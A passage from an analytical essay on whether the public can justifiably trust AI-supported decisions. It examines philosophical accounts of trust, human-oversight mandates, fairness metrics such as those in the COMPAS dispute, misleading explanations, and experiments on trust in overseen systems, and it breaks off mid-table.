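Simion and Kelp think Baier's account requires too much psychology. People sensibly ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the answer does not depend on whether the car has goodwill. On their own account, being trustworthy means having a strong disposition to fulfil one's obligations, and an AI system's obligations come from its functions. Some functions come from the designer's intentions, and others come from history. Knives still exist because earlier knives cut well and people benefited, so a knife ought to cut, whatever its designer intended. When the two kinds of function conflict, the historical one takes priority. A cancer tool designed without the ability to recognise simple tumours is untrustworthy even though it works as designed, because such tools exist to find tumours.

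This would also explain why particular items belong on lists such as the EU's seven requirements for trustworthy AI. Simion and Kelp object that such lists come without a rationale. In their view, a property belongs on the list for a given kind of system only if the system needs it to fulfil its function. A credit-scoring system should be explainable because a rejected applicant needs to know how to improve her score, but a diagnostic system need not be explainable to patients, who would understand little. By the same reasoning, human oversight might be essential for some systems and pointless for others.

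The weakness of this account is that a system may stay in use because it benefits someone other than the people it assesses. Lenders buy credit scores because the scores reduce defaults. A score that did this while treating one group of applicants unfairly would still fulfil the function that keeps it in use. For their account to require fairness, Simion and Kelp would have to say whose benefit counts. Legislators make roughly that decision when they give providers and lenders duties towards applicants.

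### Reliability without trust

Dorsch and Deroy (2024), in *Quasi-Metacognitive Machines*, accept that AI cannot be morally trustworthy but deny that this is a loss. They treat trustworthiness as reliability plus a moral element, that of doing the right thing for the right reasons. To see what the moral element would contribute, they consider the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which an American child welfare service uses to score calls alleging mistreatment. If the score reaches a threshold, the service must investigate. Otherwise a human screener decides whether to investigate, using the score as one piece of information.

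The screener needs to know when to follow the score. Dorsch and Deroy propose a second score for how reliable the first one is, along with an explanation, for example that the result depends heavily on a parent's recent drug charge. Giving the tool moral feelings would not help her, because if it reported that fear lay behind a score of 15 out of 20, she would still have to find out whether 15 was right.

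Dorsch and Deroy suggest the F1 score as one measure. If *P* is the share of flagged cases that the system was right to flag, and *R* is the share of cases needing a flag that received one, then F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*). But F1 sums up performance over a whole set of test cases and is the same for every call, so the screener cannot use it to decide which calls to doubt. She would need a probability estimate for the individual case, which Dorsch and Deroy also mention and some systems produce.

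Their proposal has a more serious limit as an account of public trust, because the reliability score goes to the screener and is never seen by the parents under suspicion, who are vulnerable to her judgement as well as to the tool. Dorsch and Deroy also restrict their claim to systems whose outputs developers can test against a known truth. The Allegheny tool predicts whether child welfare services will be involved with a family in the long term, which is not quite the same as whether a child is in danger. A score could be very reliable about long-term involvement and still mislead about danger.

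Dorsch and Deroy explain well when people need trust. Someone might let her partner cut her hair, though he has never cut hair before, because she knows he is considerate and will be careful. She relies on his good character in place of a track record. Similarly, a patient at BetterTogether who doesn't know how many of DocBot's mistakes her doctor catches relies on the doctor's conscientiousness. This may be the best she can do, but conscientious people can still be bad at cutting hair or spotting a machine's errors.

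### Trusting the institution

The simplest reply to the objection is that the public does not have to trust the AI system at all. Slosser, Aasa and Olsen, in *Trustworthy AI*, describe trust as a relation in which somebody trusts somebody else to do something. A claimant may trust a caseworker to decide her benefit claim, or trust the benefits office to handle such claims properly. The AI system is part of how the office handles them. Ryan does not dispute this. In one of his examples, eBay's users rely on its website and algorithms but trust the company.

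Knowles and Richards move the object of trust further away still, to what they call "AI-as-an-institution". This is the arrangement of rules, regulators and penalties that governs the companies that build AI and the offices that use it. If the arrangement works, people can live with AI systems they know nothing about.

An example that Ryan takes from the philosopher Nancy Potter is a problem for this reply too. A sexist employer treats his female staff well only because he fears legal sanctions. They can rely on him, but according to Ryan they do not trust him, and he could disappoint but not betray them. A hospital that reviews AI treatment plans only to avoid a fine seems to be in the same position. If trust requires goodwill, an oversight mandate can make hospitals reliable but never trustworthy.

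Hawley's account of trust avoids this result. As Slosser and colleagues present it, to trust someone to do something is to believe that she has a commitment to do it and to rely on her to meet it, whatever her motives. A hospital that announces that its doctors review every plan has made a commitment, and its patients could rightly feel betrayed if the doctors were signing plans unread. This seems the better standard for institutions, because a claimant does not need the benefits office to like her. Still, Potter's employer would presumably behave worse if the sanctions disappeared, so the safety of trusting an institution that complies out of fear depends on how well the sanctions are enforced.

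### An argument for the mandates

With institutions as the object of trust, the case for the mandates can go ahead. Most of the material for it is in Knowles and Richards, though they do not set it out as premises:

1. The public cannot check AI-supported decisions for itself.
2. Binding rules require institutions to check them.
3. These rules are effective and enforced.
4. The public has reason to believe that they are.
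5. So the public's trust in these decisions is justified.

The argument needs one premise about how well the rules work and another about the public's reasons for thinking they work. Ryan quotes the philosopher Onora O'Neill's claim that being trustworthy "is neither necessary nor sufficient" for gaining trust. Similarly, rules could work without anyone having reason to think so, or fail even though people had good reason to think they worked.

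Knowles and Richards defend the first premise by arguing that ordinary people lack the expertise to assess an AI system, encounter too many systems to assess them all, and often do not know when they have encountered one. They add that people cannot refuse the systems that make decisions about them, so their distrust puts no pressure on anyone to improve.

This is also why the rules have to be binding. Many companies publish ethical principles, and some may well follow them. But Knowles and Richards want the power to guarantee good conduct to lie with the institution as a whole and not with the benevolence of particular firms. They add that trust is stronger when people see checks on those who hold power. (A "guarantee" is probably too much to ask for. O'Neill remarks that trust becomes redundant when an outcome is certain, so regulation that leaves some risk also leaves something to trust.)

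The premise that the rules are effective and enforced combines two claims, since regulators can enforce a rule that doesn't work or neglect one that does. Slosser and colleagues examined the draft AI Act's requirement that high-risk systems have an interface through which people can oversee them. They found the requirement uncontroversial and thought that it neither adds to nor subtracts from citizens' trust in an institution, since an interface does not ensure that anyone uses it, let alone uses it well. A regulator could therefore fully enforce the requirement without improving any decisions.

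Enforcement is also difficult, partly because an AI system can discriminate using data that seem unrelated to race or sex, so the people it harms may never notice or complain. Knowles and Richards therefore want companies to document their systems for expert auditors. They also want a growing body of decisions about particular systems, similar to case law, so that different regulators reach consistent verdicts.

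The fourth premise is the hardest to establish. Knowles and Richards borrow the sociological term "facework" for conduct by which an institution's representatives show that it upholds its own rules. Good facework includes publicly withdrawing a harmful system instead of hiding the problem. People also rely on symbols, such as the white coat that identifies a doctor. This plausibly explains how trust arises, but it doesn't show that the trust is warranted, since an impostor can also wear a white coat. Knowles and Richards count certification as good facework only "if it represents a genuine auditing process", and most people cannot see whether it does.

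Some signals give the public better reasons than others to trust AI-supported decisions. A published list of fines and withdrawn systems would be difficult to produce if nobody were enforcing the rules, whereas any company can announce that a human oversees its AI.

### What an overseer might be for

Knowles and Richards look mainly to auditors. They mention a human in the loop only briefly, when they ask whether bias in an AI component matters if a human compensates for it. They answer that, for the person affected by a decision, the whole system could be trustworthy even if the component is not, and that a perfect component would not by itself make the system trustworthy. But an overseer might do more than compensate for bias.

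In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) distinguish several roles for a human overseer. In a corrective role, she fixes errors, adapts an output to an unusual situation or counteracts bias. In a resilience role, she is the backstop if the system breaks down. She may also give reasons for the decision (a justificatory role), protect the dignity of the person it affects (a dignitary role) or answer for the decision (an accountability role). They also describe a "MABA-MABA trap", named after the engineers' shorthand for "men are better at, machines are better at". Policymakers fall into it when they worry about something an algorithm cannot do and add a human to make up for it. Crootof and colleagues recommend regulating the combined system of human and machine instead, which requires deciding what the human is there to do.

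These roles support four reasons to trust an overseen decision. The most familiar is that the overseer corrects errors. The Allegheny tool tends to raise a family's score as allegations accumulate, but parents in a custody dispute sometimes report each other repeatedly. A screener who recognises such a feud can give those reports less weight than the tool does. If screeners do this well, the screening gets more cases right, which gives families a reason to trust it.

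A second reason is that somebody is answerable for the decision. Suppose a fraud-detection system flags a disabled man and a benefits office stops his payments. If an official took that decision, her manager or a tribunal can ask her why and penalise her if she was careless, so the man may trust the office more.

People may also trust a decision because they can contest it. A woman might be denied a loan because her credit file contains the debt of someone with the same name. The lender doesn't know this, but she does, and a human reviewer could look at her evidence and reverse the decision. Slosser and colleagues think that people's acceptance of an administrative system depends mainly on whether they can trust that its decisions are correct and can be remedied. Knowles and Richards see a benefit to others as well, since lawsuits over AI would help establish what counts as acceptable.

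The last reason is dignity. A defendant at a bail hearing may want a judge to hear that he looks after his mother, even if it changes nothing. Solove and Matsumi (2024) argue that decisions about people involve moral and emotional considerations that algorithms are not ready to handle and may never be. They add that automated decisions rely on what can be quantified, which can change the nature of the decision itself. A review of Brennan-Marquez and Henderson's *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* on the legal site Jotwell gives a more political version of the argument. In this version, anyone who dispenses justice in a democracy under the rule of law should also be subject to the laws she applies, a condition an algorithm cannot meet because, unlike a judge, it could never be a defendant.

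### If decisions become no more accurate

Suppose BetterTogether's doctors introduce as many errors as they correct. The public can then no longer trust the hospital because of any accuracy the doctors add to its plans. The doctors' resilience role might still be a reason for trust. A doctor who contributes nothing in an ordinary year might still notice when a faulty update makes DocBot recommend ten times the normal dose, and figures from ordinary years would not show this.

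Having an official answerable for a decision can still matter, but only if she had the authority to decide otherwise. If she must follow the system's output and takes the blame when it is wrong, she is a scapegoat, and her presence may protect the people who chose the system. She must also be able to give reasons. Telling a man who has lost his benefits that the system scored him at 34 does not explain the decision. The law could hold the benefits office liable without any overseer, but an overseer who considered his case can explain why it was decided as it was.

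Letting people contest decisions can work even where routine review does not, because a person who objects brings new facts, while a reviewer who has only the system's inputs may have nothing to add. The person needs to know enough about the reasons for the decision to see what to dispute, and the reviewer needs the authority to change the outcome. Reviewers must also judge objections accurately, since the right to object is worth little if they reject good objections as readily as bad ones. Nor does the right help people who never realise they have something to object to.

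Dignity is the reason for trust that depends least on accuracy. It requires time to listen, so even a kind judge can't offer it if she has only thirty seconds per defendant. Critics will also find it the easiest reason to dismiss, because a defendant might well prefer an accurate algorithm to a sympathetic judge who wrongly sends him to jail. They have a point. Being heard still has value, but a defendant who has reason to trust that the court will listen to him doesn't therefore have reason to trust that it will decide his case correctly.

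### Being in the loop and appearing to be

All four reasons depend on an overseer who actually takes part, but the public can usually see, at most, whether someone appears to. A decision may seem to come from a human when the system has in effect made it alone, or it may seem automatic when people are working behind the scenes.

The first mismatch can arise without anyone lying. Slosser and colleagues imagine a factory worker who pulls a lever whenever a bell rings. The job is manual, but it leaves the worker nothing to decide. Likewise, a caseworker who ticks boxes on a checklist may decide every case herself and exercise no more judgement than a computer would. Slosser and colleagues point out that keeping a human in the loop can hide strict rule-following, because people assume the human is using discretion. The argument about role reversal has the same gap, since an official who approves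 whatever the system recommends is subject to the law like everyone else but has not judged anybody.

Cases where the human is hidden get less attention. Suppose a claimant fills in an online form believing that a computer will process it, but a clerk reads each answer. The clerk may correct errors just as well as a visible one would. But the claimant doesn't know that she could have explained her situation to someone, and she may feel wronged if she finds out that a stranger read what she thought she was telling a machine. So an overseer can improve accuracy without being seen, but the claimant can be heard only if the overseer takes part and she can address them. An overseer who only appears to take part neither improves accuracy nor hears the claimant, but may still make people trust the decision.

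### Why the requirements need one another

Oversight is only one of the requirements meant to justify trust, and it does not work well without fairness and transparency. Suppose a hiring tool shortlists 300 of 1,000 men and 200 of 1,000 equally qualified women. A recruiter who checks the rejected women one by one may find a plausible reason for each rejection, such as a gap in employment or a missing certificate, because the unfairness is visible only in the totals. She can compensate for the difference only if somebody measures it and tells her about it. She also needs a standard of fairness to decide whether the difference calls for a correction and how large that correction should be.

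Fairness rules also depend on the other two requirements. A provider's test for bias changes nothing unless someone can see the result and has the authority to act on it. The test also does not show whether recruiters overrule the tool more readily for some applicants than for others.

Transparency helps only if somebody can use the information. Knowles and Richards argue that explaining a system's inner workings to the public can erode trust, because it suggests that individuals have to do the checking themselves. They want the details to go to auditors, who would also need an agreed way of translating statistics into legal ideas such as discrimination. This seems right for deciding whether a system is good enough to use. It is less convincing for the woman with somebody else's debt on her file, who needs to know that the debt counted against her, though not how the algorithm works.

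### Which premises can evidence test?

Few people would dispute that the public cannot check these systems, though individuals often know the facts about themselves better than any auditor. Binding laws require institutions to check them, but with gaps and, in the AI Act's case, a delay.

The claim that the rules are effective is the one most open to empirical testing. The relevant evidence depends on which reason for trust is at stake:

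| Reason to trust the decision | What the overseer needs | Evidence that it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| She corrects errors | Skill at telling wrong outputs from right ones | Her changes do as much harm as good |
| She answers for the decision | Authority to decide otherwise, and reasons to give | She cannot say why the case went as it did |
| She hears objections | Authority to change the outcome | Well-founded objections rarely succeed |
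| She treats people with dignity | Time to listen | She spends seconds on each case |

An institution that defends its overseers on one of these grounds should produce the matching evidence.

Researchers can also test part of the claim that the public has reason to believe in the rules. They can find out what people know about oversight. They can also adapt Jacovi and Miller's experiment by varying the quality of oversight and measuring whether trust changes with it.

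Evidence will not settle how much dignity matters when protecting it reduces accuracy, because that is a question of value. Facts about a system of rules also do not establish that a particular claimant should trust a particular office. O'Neill, as Ryan quotes her, expects competent people with the same evidence to agree on how reliable someone is, but not on whether to trust them. For example, if two people read the same figures on a benefits office, one who had once lost her payments by mistake might reasonably want more evidence before trusting it again.

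## Do fairness and transparency rules give the public evidence or only reassurance?

The case for trusting AI-supported decisions depends on the public having reason to believe that the rules work. Fairness and transparency requirements may not provide that reason, even though they make institutions test or disclose something. A company may be able to choose which fairness test its system has to pass, and experiments suggest that people sometimes find an explanation reassuring even when it contains no information.

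### What "fair" can mean

A well-known dispute about fair algorithms concerns COMPAS, a tool that estimates how likely an American defendant is to reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely to be rated high-risk as white defendants who did not. Northpointe, the tool's developer, replied that a high-risk rating was right about equally often for both groups. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) showed that these claims could both be true, because if two groups reoffend at different rates, a tool whose high-risk ratings are right equally often for both must have different error rates for each group.

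She compares four measures of fairness:

| Measure | What must be equal across groups |
|---|---|
| Calibration | The share who reoffend among people with the same score |
| Predictive parity | The share who reoffend among people with a high-risk rating |
| Error rate balance | The share of non-reoffenders with a high-risk rating, and the share of reoffenders with a low-risk one |
| Statistical parity | The share of people with a high-risk rating |

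Northpointe was defending predictive parity, while ProPublica was complaining about error rate balance. One equation, which holds for each group separately, connects the two:

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

- *p*, the base rate, is the share of the group who reoffend.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of people with a high-risk rating who reoffend.
- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of reoffenders whom the tool rates low-risk.
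- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of non-reoffenders whom the tool rates high-risk.

The equation follows from counting people. In a group of *N*, *pN* people reoffend, and the tool correctly flags *pN*(1 − FNR) of them. Multiplying this by (1 − PPV)/PPV, the ratio of false flags to correct ones, gives the number of false flags. Dividing that by the number of people who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives the false positive rate.

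Suppose a tool rates defendants in two groups of 1,000. In each group, 70 per cent of the people it flags as high-risk reoffend (a PPV of 0.7), and it misses 30 per cent of those who reoffend (an FNR of 0.3). In the first group, 500 people reoffend and the tool flags 350 of them. Since those 350 are 70 per cent of everyone flagged, it also flags 150 of the 500 who do not reoffend, a false positive rate of 30 per cent. In the second group, 300 people reoffend. The tool flags 210 of them and 90 of the 700 others, a false positive rate of 12.9 per cent. A high-risk rating is equally reliable in both groups, but a defendant who would not reoffend is more than twice as likely to get one in the first group.

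The developer could lower the first group's false positive rate to 12.9 per cent, but only by giving up something else. If the tool still caught 70 per cent of reoffenders, a high-risk rating would be right 84 per cent of the time in the first group and 70 per cent in the second, so the same rating would mean different things. If the rating kept its meaning, the tool would have to miss 70 per cent of the first group's reoffenders instead of 30 per cent. (A tool that never erred would avoid the problem, as there would be no errors to distribute.)

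Chouldechova also works out how unequal error rates affect penalties. If a high-risk rating adds a fixed amount to a penalty, the average penalty for non-reoffenders differs between the two groups by that amount multiplied by the difference in their false positive rates. In the example, if the rating added 60 days in custody, non-reoffenders in the first group would be held about ten days longer on average than those in the second.

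In the COMPAS data she analysed, from one American county, the base rates of recorded reoffending were 51 per cent for black defendants and 39 per cent for white defendants. These rates may partly reflect where the police look for crime. A test that relies on such records cannot reveal bias in the records themselves.

### What a citizen may infer from "fair"

If a court says only that its risk tool is fair, a defendant can infer that the tool passed some test. If the court adds that the test was for predictive parity, she can infer that a high-risk rating is right about equally often in the groups that were compared. She still doesn't know whether people who would not reoffend are as likely to be detained in one group as in another.

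She also cannot infer that the tool is accurate. Rating defendants by coin toss would achieve error rate balance, since half of the non-reoffenders and half of the reoffenders in every group would get the wrong rating.

Institutions can also choose which fairness measure to report. *Fair Enough?* (2023) warns that an organisation could cherry-pick a simple fairness technique to create the false impression that its system respects ethical values. The developer of the tool in the example could truthfully advertise its predictive parity without mentioning its false positive rates.

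Asking the public which measure it prefers may not settle the matter. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, had 85 people rate the fairness of three versions of a hospital's cancer-detection system. Two versions were equally accurate for two racial groups, one at the level of the group that was easier to diagnose and the other at the average level. The third was more accurate for one group than the other, for example 88 per cent compared with 78 per cent.

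Participants preferred equal accuracy when they had no information about differences between the groups, or when models trained on each group separately did equally well. When the separately trained models differed in accuracy, participants often considered the version with an accuracy gap fairer, even though nobody does better under it than under the equal-accuracy version. They seem to have accepted a gap when they thought one group's cases were inherently harder. Tong and colleagues give conflicting accounts of how an imbalance in the training data affected these judgements. The participants came from university mailing lists, graduate dormitories and online data-science groups, so other people might judge differently. But if the finding holds more widely, people want to know why a gap exists, and they couldn't learn that from any of the four measures.

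### Transparent to whom?

Like fairness, transparency needs to be specified, because different people need different information about a decision. A rejected loan applicant needs the reasons for her rejection in a form she can check and dispute. The loan officer who oversees the system needs help telling a wrong score from a right one before she acts on it. An auditor needs access to the system and its data to run his own tests. The wider public, who will never see an individual file, needs to know how often decisions are wrong, for whom, and who checked.

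Information that is useful to one audience can be useless to another. A lender might correctly tell an applicant that her income was too low, but the public learns nothing from this about the lender's other decisions. The applicant can't work out from an error rate for 100,000 applications whether the lender got hers wrong. The law mostly gives individuals a right to an explanation and leaves the public with little information about performance. Any public trust based on transparency therefore has to rest on explanations, or on knowing that they are available.

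### Do explanations make oversight better?

Ferrario and Loi argue that explanations can support the public's trust in a doctor who uses an AI system, but not the doctor's own trust in the system. They give two reasons why the doctor's trust should not depend on explanations. First, she can learn how reliable the system is from its results on test cases. An opaque system that has succeeded on many varied cases deserves more trust than an explainable one tested on only a few. Second, a doctor who studies an explanation to check a plan is monitoring the system, whereas trust, as Ferrario and Loi understand it, means monitoring it less. They accept that developers can use explanations to find faults before a system's release, but say the doctor's trust should then rest on how well the improved system performs.

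A patient, however, has to trust the doctor and DocBot together, and the pair would be more reliable if an explanation helped the doctor tell wrong plans from right ones. Because test data on such pairs are lacking, Ferrario and Loi regard explainability as a reasonable proxy for the pairs' reliability.

The argument works only if explanations help users detect errors. Ferrario and Loi acknowledge this and call for experiments to test it. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026) summarises two earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, participants accepted AI advice more readily when it came with an explanation, but their decisions were no more accurate. In the other, by Zhang and colleagues, explanations that went beyond the AI's confidence in its advice had no significant effect on trust and could make decisions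 less accurate. If explanations mainly make users more willing to accept AI advice, they make automation bias worse.

Daish and colleagues report a better result from their own experiment. They asked 48 Americans with no relevant expertise to decide whether to grant parole to candidates with profiles adapted from COMPAS data. Each participant made eight decisions alone, 16 with an AI recommendation, and 32 with a recommendation and a chart of the AI's supposed ethnic bias. The team simulated the AI, whose recommendations were right half the time, and generated the charts from random numbers.

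Participants were right about 60 per cent of the time in all three conditions. But the average gap between their accuracy for black and white candidates was 27 percentage points when they decided alone, 17 when they had recommendations and 11 when they also had charts. The gap between men and women shrank similarly. Daish and colleagues conclude that the charts made decisions fairer.

Differences in the number of decisions between conditions could account for most or all of this improvement. Daish and colleagues measured the size of each participant's gap but not its direction, so random errors do not cancel out. Someone who judges four black and four white candidates can easily get three of one group and two of the other right by luck, which is a gap of 25 points. Luck matters less with 16 candidates in each group. An unbiased participant who was right 60 per cent of the time would have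 an average gap of about 27 points in the first condition, 19 in the second and 14 in the third. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation before the study found no significant effect of the differing numbers, but it is hard to see how that can be right when chance alone reproduces the pattern so closely.

Even if the effect is real, participants could not have learned anything about the AI from random charts. The experiment also did not measure trust in the decisions. For now, a patient who hears that DocBot explains its plans has no good reason to conclude that her doctor catches more of its mistakes.

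### Reassurance without information

People comply more readily with a request that comes with a justification, even if the justification is empty. In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (2019), Eiband, Buschek and Krémer tested whether the same effect occurs with software. They divided 30 people into three groups and showed them a prototype that gave nutrition recommendations with a real explanation, an empty one or none. The empty explanations seemed to produce about as much trust as the real ones. But with roughly ten people per group, the experiment could easily have missed a sizeable difference.

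The effect does not appear everywhere. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had been winners or losers at the Eurovision Song Contest. Some participants received plausible explanations of the AI's predictions that did not reflect how it worked. They were less likely to follow the AI than those who received no explanation, and participants in general tended to go with their own intuition. A benefit claimant may be easier to reassure, because she is unlikely to have strong intuitions about a fraud score, whereas most people have opinions about pop songs.

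Poor explanations can also reduce trust in a good system. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to humans, regardless of the accuracy they had observed. Longer explanations do not necessarily help. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (2026) reports an experiment on software agents that choose actions based on explicit beliefs, desires and intentions. Full explanations of an agent's choice lowered trust compared with no explanation. Participants trusted the system more when the explanation covered only why the agent had chosen one action over a particular alternative. Because the system was trustworthy, the full explanations reduced warranted trust.

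An experiment on government decisions comes closer to the situations oversight laws address. The University of Tokyo's *Explainable AI for Government* summarises the experiment, in which Aoki, Tatsumi and colleagues surveyed senior officers of Japanese companies in 2022. In one scenario, a ministry's algorithm had rejected their company's grant application, and in another, a tax authority's algorithm had selected the company for an inspection. Some respondents read that the authority gave no explanation. The others read a general description of the type of explanation it offered, such as how much each factor counted or what changes would have led to a better outcome.

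Some of these descriptions made respondents rate the decision as fairer, more accurate or more trustworthy, though the pattern differed between the scenarios and no description improved perceived fairness in the tax case. No respondent received an actual explanation. An authority's willingness to explain itself is a good reason to think better of it, and a company could use the explanation to challenge the decision. But it is a weaker reason to believe the decision was accurate, because an authority can offer to explain a wrong decision as easily as a right one.

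### Explanations that mislead

An institution can even choose an explanation because it conceals a problem. Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019), in *How do I fool you?*, tested this on law students with at least some familiarity with bail decisions. The students most often said that a bail tool should consider previous jail time and missed court dates, and ignore race and gender. Lakkaraju and Bastani then built a tool that used race and gender and ignored jail time and missed court dates.

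They also produced three simplified descriptions of the tool, each of which matched its answers in at least 97 per cent of cases. They showed each of 41 students either the tool's actual rules or one of the descriptions, chosen at random, and asked the students whether they would trust the tool enough to deploy it.

| What students saw | Share who would deploy the tool |
|---|---|
| The actual rules, with race and gender | 9.1% |
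| A description with race, gender and the factors students wanted | 10% |
| A description with neither | 70% |
| A description with only the factors students wanted | 88% |

Each group had only about ten students, but the differences are too large to be due to chance. They also can't be due to the tool's quality, because the tool was the same every time.

The descriptions could be so accurate and still mislead because defendants' characteristics overlap. If two characteristics always occur together, a rule that uses one gives the same results as a rule that uses the other. A description can therefore match every decision and leave out the factor that the tool uses. Lakkaraju and Bastani had warned the students that the descriptions showed correlations and not causes, but the warning did not protect them from being misled. Being able to question the system might. In a follow-up, six other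 participants could explore different descriptions interactively, such as by asking how the tool treated defendants of different races, and only one of them trusted it. Six people are too few to show that interactive explanations work, but the result suggests that it matters who chooses the questions.

Aïvodji and colleagues call making an unfair system look fair "fairwashing". In *Fairwashing* (2019), they present LaundryML, an algorithm that searches for simple sets of rules that closely imitate an opaque system and score well on fairness. An organisation could publish such rules as an explanation of how it decides. They showed on real data that this is feasible both for describing a whole system and for explaining single decisions.

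The single-decision version is a particular problem for the right to an explanation. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a hypothetical bank that favours one demographic group without good reason. A rejected applicant would have received the loan if she had either belonged to that group or earned twice as much, but the bank mentions only her income. The explanation is true and takes the form recommended by the Court of Justice of the European Union, describing how different data would have changed the result. But it omits the applicant's best ground for a challenge. This research does not show how often banks or public authorities do such things, but it does show that an individual would have little chance of noticing.

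### Do people respond to evidence of performance?

Accuracy figures seem more promising. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin et al., 2019) reports large randomised experiments that varied both the accuracy people read about and the accuracy they observed. Both affected trust, and the effect of the stated figure could change with what people observed. This is encouraging for users who see a system's results, but the public mostly sees only the stated figure and would presumably respond to it even if it were wrong.

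Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026), in *When Life Gives You AI*, examined whether disclosure helps people avoid bad systems. Their 330 participants made 30 decisions about skin cancer images, loan applications and hotel reviews that might be fake. Each time, they could decide for themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90 per cent of the time and bad ones 15 per cent. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy score, but a third of the bad systems also had a high score.

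Participants who saw the scores did not delegate more often, but they chose bad systems less often. This gave them about 1.2 more correct decisions out of ten when three of the ten systems were bad, about 0.8 more when six were bad, and no significant improvement when nine were bad. With nine bad systems, only one of the four high-scoring systems was good, so the score was a poor guide. A certificate for trustworthy AI would have the same problem if many bad systems could obtain it.

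Erlei and colleagues also tested full disclosure, which let participants identify the good system with certainty. Participants then mostly avoided the bad systems. But they delegated only 57.7 per cent of their decisions, even though few could have matched a system that was right 90 per cent of the time. A good deal of misplaced distrust therefore remained even when participants had complete and reliable information.

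Participants who were given no scores learned little from experience, even though they found out after every decision whether it was right. A benefit claimant may receive one decision in several years and never find out whether it was correct. She also cannot choose another system, so better information could help her only to object, complain or vote.

### Disclosures that trust could follow

For trust to be warranted, a disclosure has to change when decisions get worse. Many of the things that institutions can disclose would stay the same:

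| Disclosure | Would it change if decisions got worse? |
|---|---|
| "Our system is fair" | Not if the institution can find another measure that the system passes |
| "We explain our decisions" | No |
| The reasons for one decision | Perhaps, if they are faithful, but only for that case |
| The AI system's error rates by group | Yes, unless the overseers are what got worse |
| Error rates of final decisions by group | Yes |

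Error rates of final decisions are the best evidence on this list because they cover the system and the overseer together, but they are also the hardest to obtain. A lender never finds out whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid, and a court cannot observe whether a jailed defendant would have reoffended if released. Someone would have to estimate these errors, for instance by having experts re-examine a random sample of cases. Testing the overseers separately would help locate the cause of any problem.

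Institutions should also have to publish each group's base rate, positive predictive value and both error rates. This is less burdensome than it sounds, because anyone who knows three of these four figures can calculate the last with Chouldechova's equation. A journalist could then work out an unflattering false positive rate that the developer had left out, or notice that the published figures are inconsistent. The figures would show the public which inequality the institution had chosen, but not which one is acceptable.

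All of this requires someone other than the institution to choose the cases and check the results, because people respond to stated accuracy whether or not it is true. A regulator would also need to set the measures in advance and require the institution to publish the results even when they are bad.

Explanations would keep the more limited role of helping individuals get decisions about them corrected. If auditors could compare a sample of explanations with the system that produced them, the public would also have some evidence that the explanations were accurate.

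## Do people trust a decision more when told that a human oversees it?

The usual evidence that human oversight raises public trust is an online experiment published in 2021 by Naomi Aoki of the University of Tokyo. Aoki tested the effect of assuring people that humans are "still in the decision loop". *Support for AI in Public Administration* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2026) reports that the assurance significantly increased Japanese participants' trust in the outcomes of AI-assisted decisions.

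In that experiment, people did trust a decision more when told that a human oversaw it. But an office whose staff approve every output without reading it could give people the same assurance. Later experiments give lawmakers less reason to expect that a mandate will create trust. Some found that human involvement had a small effect or none, and in one, a doctor and an AI system together did worse than a doctor alone.

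Demand for human involvement looks stronger in surveys. Pickering and colleagues cite British research by Haesevoets and colleagues in which people strongly preferred to have an official make the final decision, with AI only advising. Their own surveys in the UK and Japan found that people were fairly open to AI for routine administrative work and less so for complex or discretionary decisions. Australians who answered open questions in *Consumer Attitudes Towards AI in Digital Health* (2026) repeatedly asked that clinicians review what AI produces. One wanted "the information validated by a human". These answers don't show how much accuracy or money people would give up for human involvement, or whether they would notice if the clinician stopped reviewing the AI's output.

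### Trust, acceptance and perceived fairness

Researchers measure acceptance and perceived procedural fairness as well as trust. Acceptance means agreeing that AI is appropriate for a particular service. Perceived procedural fairness means judging that a decision follows suitable criteria and applies them properly, whatever the outcome. A driver might accept automated parking permits because they arrive quickly, without trusting the council that issues them. A benefit claimant might think a procedure is fair and still expect it to get her own case wrong.

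Researchers often blur these distinctions. In *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors*, Biały, Elliot and Meckin (2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that terms such as trust, acceptance and attitude were often used interchangeably. The publications used the word "trust" more than 100 times on average, but only about a tenth of them specifically studied trust.

Pickering and colleagues say that people report more trust when they feel informed about an AI system and know that humans oversee it. They cite two experiments, Aoki's and a British one on permits, but the British experiment measured acceptance and perceived fairness, not trust.

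### Choosing between imaginary permit systems

Horvath, James and colleagues (2023), in *Citizens' acceptance of artificial intelligence in public services*, ran an experiment on this question in December 2019 with 2,143 people whose demographics matched the UK's. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results. They expected that more human involvement would make AI more acceptable and make up for its defects.

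The researchers used a conjoint experiment, a method for measuring how much each feature of something affects people's choices. Respondents saw two imaginary systems for processing permit applications side by side and picked the one they preferred. Each system had six features, including its accuracy, its cost and how much of the decision a human made, each set at random. Respondents compared five pairs of systems for work visas and then five for residents' parking permits.

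Because the features varied independently, the researchers could isolate the effect of each. To find the effect of accuracy, for example, they compared how often respondents chose systems with a 99 per cent accurate algorithm and systems with an 80 per cent accurate one. Differences in cost and other features average out. The gap between the two rates is called an average marginal component effect. An effect of 4 percentage points could mean that respondents chose systems with a feature 52 per cent of the time and systems without it 48 per cent of the time.

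In the parking task, half the respondents read that permits depended on where people lived, which left officials little discretion. The other half read that permits depended on need and caring responsibilities, which left officials a lot of discretion.

| Change in the system | Visas | Parking, little discretion | Parking, much discretion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human share of the decision from none to 25% | +1 | +1 | +4 |
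| Human share from none to 50% | +3 | +1 | +1 |
| Human share from none to 75% | +4 | +3 | +1 |
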